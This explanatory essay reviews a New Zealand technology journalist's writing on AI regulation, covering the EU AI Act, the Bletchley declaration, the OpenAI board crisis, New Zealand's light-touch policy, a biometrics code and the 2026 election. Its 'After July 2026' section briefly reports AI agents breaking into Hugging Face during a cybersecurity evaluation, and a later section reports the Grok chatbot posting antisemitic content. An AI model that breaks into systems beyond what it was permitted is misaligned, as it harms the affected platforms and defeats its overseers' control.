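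In June he turned to the government's plan to cut 8,700 public service jobs and save $2.4 billion. His guest, the technologist Brandon Hutcheson, thought the cuts could lead to a redesign of how government works, and had published 160 ideas for using AI in the public sector. Hutcheson wanted agencies to sort their work into four groups before cutting anything: work AI can take over entirely, work it can take over after a transition, work that always needs human oversight, and work only people should do. He criticised the government for telling staff their jobs were at risk while expecting them to lead the automation of their own roles. Hutcheson, who works for an IT services firm and co-founded an AI company, was optimistic, but Griffin added that getting the AI strategy right was, by Hutcheson's own admission, a big "if".

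### After July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026).

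That month, the Science Media Centre, which Griffin had left eight years earlier, asked experts for their views. Tribe (2026) published their answers in *Should we put the brakes on AI?* after recent AI hacking incidents, the Anthropic resignation and calls from the heads of AI companies for international cooperation to slow development. News searches found nothing by Griffin about the break-in or the resignations, and nothing else he published after July 2026. He may have covered them in the Listener or BusinessDesk, which keep much of their journalism behind paywalls.

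## What does he want governments to do about AI?

Griffin wants governments to pass laws on AI rather than leave safety to the companies that build it. He usually points to the EU AI Act as the example to follow, and in 2023 he wanted countries around the world to agree on something like it. He also wants the New Zealand government to get more people using AI, and in his 2025 policy columns he gave that more space than safety.

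### When companies ask for rules

Griffin was writing about AI law before ChatGPT existed. *Getting in first to control artificial intelligence* (Griffin, 2020), published in BusinessDesk, describes Microsoft's campaign for a law on facial recognition. Microsoft responded to Americans' growing unease about the technology's use for surveillance by promoting a bill in Washington State, where it has its headquarters. The legislature passed the bill in March 2020, making Washington the first American state with a law specifically on facial recognition.

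In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman also asked for regulation, telling the US Congress that AI could go badly wrong. In a Listener column the next month, *The need to regulate AI is becoming urgent* (2023), Griffin called the request self-serving, because OpenAI already led the market and new rules would give it an advantage over competitors. He also found Altman contradictory for turning a non-profit meant to counter Google's power into a business with US$10 billion from Microsoft.

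Griffin still thought governments should regulate AI. This is reasonable, since Altman could be right about the danger and still stand to gain from regulation. US Vice-President JD Vance used the same suspicion to argue against regulation at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that restrictions would unfairly benefit incumbents. Griffin has not fully answered this objection, because he has not explained how to write rules that a small competitor could afford to follow.

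### The European model

Griffin did not expect much from Congress, where privacy and competition laws were already taking years. He was more impressed by the European Union, which had first drafted its AI Act in 2021 and was now hurrying to pass it. The draft he described sorted AI systems into four groups by risk:

- **Minimal risk**, such as spam filters and AI in video games. Developers would only have to follow a code of conduct.
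- **Limited risk**, such as chatbots and emotion recognition. Developers would have to make these systems transparent and explainable to regulators.
- **High risk**, such as AI used in employment, immigration and the courts. These systems would need a "conformity assessment", a check that they meet the law's requirements.
- **Unacceptable risk**, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, or live facial recognition in public places. The law would ban these uses.

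Developers would also have to join a register, keep checking their data and documentation, and train systems on representative data to reduce bias. A company that broke the law could be fined up to $50 million.

Victoria University of Wellington's *Reining in AI* (2024) recommends thinking of the Act as product safety legislation. Nina Obermaier, the EU's ambassador to New Zealand, had said much the same at a Wellington panel that Griffin reported on. He thought the plan sounded like a lot of red tape, and she replied that the EU did this all the time for all types of goods.

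Griffin thought New Zealand could learn a lot from the Act. He also expected it to have some effect in New Zealand whatever the country's own Parliament did, because large technology companies would probably apply parts of it worldwide, as they had with Europe's 2018 data rules. Later that June, the European Parliament backed the draft by 499 votes to 28. In *AI Act progress, Kim's extradition, and women-led start-ups*, Griffin called it a useful example "as we look to develop our own regulation". He was assuming that New Zealand would regulate AI, but *AI Regulation*, a 2026 survey by the law firm Bell Gully, found that the country still had no law specifically on AI.

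The EU has since delayed part of its AI Act. The Act came into force in August 2024, its bans began to apply in February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models followed that August. According to Simpson Grierson's *Regulating AI in New Zealand and abroad*, the heads of 46 large companies asked for a two-year pause, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules. The European Commission refused but then proposed to simplify the law. In July 2026 the resulting amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

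The delay matters for Griffin's argument because the high-risk group includes many of the official decisions that worry him most. Nobody will know for some time whether the conformity assessments make those decisions fairer or just produce paperwork.

### A world law in twelve months

Griffin made his most ambitious proposal in November 2023, after the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Britain, 27 other countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, agreeing that the most capable AI models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. They promised to work on transparency from AI companies, safety testing and research.

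Griffin thought this was far too little. If the risk was catastrophic, he argued in *AI governance ineffective without regulation*, the signatories should have called for specific rules to reduce it. He wanted them to start drafting a common framework at once and finish in a "12 month sprint", perhaps under the United Nations. The Europeans had already done most of the hard work. Without a common framework, he warned, each country would write its own rules, creating a confusing patchwork.

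He compared AI with nuclear energy, which has its own global safety agency, international agreements and tight regulation everywhere. The comparison shows how seriously he took the subject, but it is weak as a plan because inspectors can count fuel rods and visit reactors, while anyone with a copy of an AI model can send it across a border in minutes. Griffin also overstated the EU's law when he wrote that it would soon cover all the declaration's aims. The law mainly sorts products by their intended use, so it is better suited to a biased hiring tool than to a model that is dangerous regardless of its owner's intentions.

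A year was also a very short deadline. The EU took about three years to get from first draft to law, even though its members already share a parliament and a court. Griffin was asking only for a draft, but from countries that include the United States and China.

Countries did not adopt a common AI law, and the patchwork Griffin predicted emerged. New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024. In *NZ Joins UK Initiative For AI Safety*, Judith Collins, the minister responsible for technology, called it an important agreement and said that pressure for safety standards would come "on the international stage". Her government was not planning a domestic AI law and did not need one to sign, which rather supports Griffin's complaint that the declaration demanded little.

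On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Griffin had proposed something similar, with the same deadline, three years earlier. But Mitchell (2026) reported in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow* that New Zealand academics in computing and law thought a pact to restrain AI would be difficult to secure. They wanted the country to concentrate on oversight at home and a stronger voice in international talks.

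### Who watches the companies?

Three weeks after his Bletchley column, Griffin found another reason to want regulation. OpenAI had sacked Altman and quickly reinstated him, and most of its board had then left. In *Let's hear the other side of the OpenAI story*, Griffin wanted an internal investigation with published results, and particularly wanted to hear from Helen Toner, a board member who reportedly led the push to remove Altman. Earlier that year Toner had told the *Financial Times* that regulators and the public should oversee AI companies, and that good intentions were not enough.

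Griffin agreed with her that people should not rely on AI companies "to police themselves". He pointed out that most countries already have regulators for drugs, food, chemicals and telecommunications, and thought AI needed them too because it was moving so fast and posed "potential risks to humanity". He rarely gives such risks as a reason when speaking for himself.

The affair is better evidence for regulation than his list of industries. OpenAI had an unusual board, which was supposed to put the public interest ahead of profit. The board dismissed the chief executive, but he was back within a week. Griffin suggested that OpenAI might do best to drop its non-profit side and become an ordinary business. That would remove a check on the company, so it makes sense only if a regulator replaces that check.

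He has endorsed at least one form of oversight. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies such as OpenAI and Google to give the US government early details of their most advanced work. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in 2025, and Griffin wrote that the requirement had been "a sound idea".

### New Zealand's light touch

New Zealand politicians had largely avoided the subject. In a 2023 BusinessDesk column, *Political parties put AI regulation in the too hard basket*, Griffin wrote that he found it refreshing to hear the Green MP Chlöe Swarbrick admit at a Wellington conference that politicians did not really know what they were talking about on AI.

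After that year's election, Collins set out her policy in a July 2024 Cabinet paper, which promised a "light-touch, proportionate and risk-based" approach. According to *From innovation to implementation* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2024), the government would rely on existing laws and add new rules only to "unlock innovation or address acute risks". Buddle Findlay's *Regulatory Update Cabinet Paper On Strategic Approach To Work On AI* explains her reasoning. New Zealand had been unusually slow to adopt AI, partly because businesses lacked confidence, and she hoped they would invest if they knew that no sweeping law was coming.

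Griffin was disappointed mainly that Collins still had no proper plan to encourage responsible use of AI across the economy. This surprised him, and he called the country "rudderless" by comparison with others. His main complaint differed from that of the policy's other critics, such as Andrew Lensen, who teaches AI at Victoria University of Wellington and wanted rules on what the state may automate, such as decisions about benefits or low-level sentencing. Griffin quoted Lensen in *Biometrics code needs work but remains vital*, but said he had expected the policy's light touch all along.

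David Harvey, a retired district court judge, defended Collins in the Listener (*Applying intelligence to rules around AI*, 2024). He argued that AI changes too quickly for rigid rules, which might add red tape, discourage experiments and burden developers with costs. Different authorities might also interpret them differently. He thought some of the fear of AI came from films about machines taking over, and he opposed government interference where nobody had clearly identified a risk. Most of his case was about what regulation might do, and he gave no example of an AI law that had caused these problems, though Europe's later delays are a fairly good one. His test of a clearly identified risk would still allow a law on, say, a welfare agency's use of a biased system.

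### Faces, fingerprints and tired truck drivers

Griffin found New Zealand's rule-making reasonably advanced in only one area, biometrics, which is the use of physical features such as faces and fingerprints to identify or assess people. The Privacy Commissioner had drafted a biometrics code while the supermarket company Foodstuffs North Island was running a controversial trial of facial recognition in its stores. Of about 250 responses to the draft, 180 came from individuals, who were generally worried and wanted proper regulation. Businesses called the code onerous and ambiguous, and Graeme Muller, head of the industry body NZTech, complained to ministers in an open letter.

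Griffin read the draft code and took a position between them. He wanted organisations to have twelve months to comply, up from six, and he wanted better provisions on Māori data. He thought people had a right to know when someone was collecting their biometric data, but that the notices should be short and clear enough for people to read. If the code allowed companies to copy photos from websites, he thought they should use the photos only for a stated purpose and let people opt out.

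His main disagreement was over a proposed ban on using biometrics to work out someone's health, mood, attentiveness, fatigue, gender or ethnicity. Griffin agreed with Muller that the ban would rule out some useful products, such as a truck camera that detects when the driver is getting tired. He would allow such a camera if its use was proportionate, the company explained it and the driver opted in. But he acknowledged that a driver who refuses might lose pay or face discipline, so the driver's agreement may not mean much. He did not solve this problem, but he told the commissioner to "stay the course". The commissioner issued a final code in 2025 and gave organisations that already used biometrics nine months to comply.

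This is Griffin's most detailed writing on regulation, and one of the more useful pieces, because he discussed a specific text and said which parts he would change.

### From "a strength" to a "nothingburger"

Griffin came closest to Collins's view in February 2025, in *The AI guardrails schism*, a BusinessDesk column that the Institute of Directors republished. The United States and Britain had just refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration, which New Zealand supported. Under the heading "Light-touch regulation a strength", Griffin suggested that lighter regulation could attract AI companies and researchers to New Zealand. He said that the country must stay committed to ethical AI, but that it also needed to "get real" and use the technology more now that the consensus on strict rules was weakening.

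Even then, he complained that the government was doing very little to police AI or to encourage people to use it.

The government published its national AI strategy in July 2025. Lensen (2025), in *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'*, noted that the strategy's title includes the phrase "Investing with Confidence". Griffin's Griffin on Tech column that week used the word "nothingburger" in its headline, which he credited to Collin Bjork of Massey University.

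Bjork had used the phrase in the Science Media Centre's Expert Reaction *NZ's first national AI strategy released*. His two main reasons were that the strategy contained few new policies or investments and that it set out no practical steps on safety and ethics. Griffin quoted only the first and wrote that he agreed entirely.

Most of his own complaints were economic too, including the one about displaced workers. The strategy estimated that AI could add $76 billion to the economy by 2038, but Griffin saw no serious effort to achieve that growth. He contrasted this with the attention ministers gave to the much smaller space industry, and with Australia's National AI Centre, which existed to promote AI adoption. On ethics, he mainly quoted Lensen, who wanted clear legislation and well-funded enforcement.

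Griffin had also changed his mind about who gains from light-touch regulation, or at least had come to see a drawback. He now thought it might hurt New Zealand firms that export software to places with AI laws, because they have to obey those laws anyway and weak rules at home give them no practice. Weak rules could still attract some foreign companies, but he did not try to work out which effect is larger.

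Adrian Clark of the University of Canterbury was more positive about the strategy than some other experts. He thought it sensible to concentrate on using AI in farming, health care and education rather than compete with the tech giants in building large models, but he wanted more detail on ethics and jobs.

Griffin made his strongest demand for a law that week in a separate item about Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. Grok had been producing antisemitic posts and praise for Hitler. Griffin called the posts a warning about building "edgy" AI without ethical brakes, and asked for guardrails "backed by legislation that actually works". He did not say what the legislation should require, or how New Zealand could enforce it against Musk.

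### Could a small country enforce an AI law?

Tom Barraclough, a legal researcher whom Griffin interviewed in October 2025, takes that problem seriously. In a set of slides, Barraclough explains why he thinks New Zealand will not get an AI Act. It would be difficult to write, the country has limited influence, and companies might leave such a small market. Laws on privacy, workplace safety and patients' rights already cover some of the harm, and New Zealanders benefit from other countries' rules. He expects any new law to be narrow, such as one on crimes involving fake images or recordings.

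Academics disagreed in a 2025 open letter. One of them told the Science Media Centre that it would be "exceptionally naive" to continue on the present path. The academic thought New Zealand should use its late start to study other countries' laws, then either pass an AI Act or revise its existing laws. The second option is fairly close to Barraclough's.

His argument is strong against a law aimed at OpenAI or X but much weaker against rules for the government's own use of AI, since agencies cannot leave the country and ministers can tell them what to do. Griffin's April 2026 interview with Cécile Meier showed how little ministers had done. A framework covers AI across the public service, but it is not binding. According to Griffin's notes for The Business of Tech, Inland Revenue was using AI in its debt collection models, while the children's ministry, Oranga Tamariki, had blocked outside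 AI tools because of the risks. Both were working under the same guidance. Binding rules for agencies would be cheaper and quicker than anything he proposed in 2023, though Griffin does not call for them in the notes.

### Australia and the 2026 election

In an undated column, *Australia has lost the plot on tech regulation*, Griffin wrote that he had held Australia up as an example to New Zealand for years, such as when it made Google and Meta take notice of news publishers, but now had doubts. In July 2025 he had listed it among the markets that had AI regulation or would soon have it.

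Australia took a modest step in July 2026, when its prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an Office of AI inside his own department. He wanted it to replace the existing approach of regulating "issue-by-issue, sector-by-sector", which suggests that Australia still had no general AI law. The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where's all the AI policy?* (2026) quotes Lensen calling a similar office an obvious and cheap step for New Zealand. MacManus (2026), in *New Zealand is falling behind on tech regulations*, also thought Australia was well ahead in standing up to large technology companies.

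In early August, three months before New Zealand's election, The Spinoff found that only the Greens had released an AI policy, which was a one-year pause on consents for new data centres, so Griffin's complaint from 2023 still applied. The New Zealand Labour Party's *Making AI work for NZ* (2026), published in September, promised an Office of AI, a senior minister in charge, and standards to keep people accountable for decisions that affect others' lives. The Greens then pledged to regulate AI, as the Otago Daily Times' *'We don't work for AI'* (2026) reported.

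In May, Griffin had interviewed another party leader, Qiulae Wong of the centrist Opportunity Party. She told him that New Zealand needed "gold standard" AI rules, strict about results but open to innovation, so that founders could build their products at home rather than in London or San Francisco. Her proposal combines the two things Griffin has asked for, although he does not describe the rules in his notes. Her party was polling at about 3%, below the 5% it needed to enter Parliament, but he thought it might have momentum.

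He was right about that. Opportunity won seven seats on 7 November 2026, and the governing parties won 65 of the 130, one short of a majority, according to the Associated Press' *Deadlocked final result in New Zealand's election leaves a centrist newcomer* (2026). The left-wing parties had no majority either. Inquisitr's *New Zealand PM Luxon's coalition falls a seat short of majority* (2026) warned that the country might need another election if Opportunity and the governing parties could not agree.

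Prime Minister Christopher Luxon had repeatedly promised not to work with Opportunity, but he met Wong on 29 November. Reuters' *New Zealand PM Luxon holds 'constructive' coalition talks with Opportunity's Wong* (2026) reported that talks could run into the new year. They were still under way on 1 December, when Chapman's *Untangling the spider's web of coalition negotiations* (2026) described where each party stood.

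Wong may not use her position to get AI rules. The Opportunity Party's *Our Bottom Lines for 2026* (2026) lists five policies that any partner must accept. They cover prices, political donations and lobbying, health, the oceans and climate, but not AI, so she can trade away her "gold standard".
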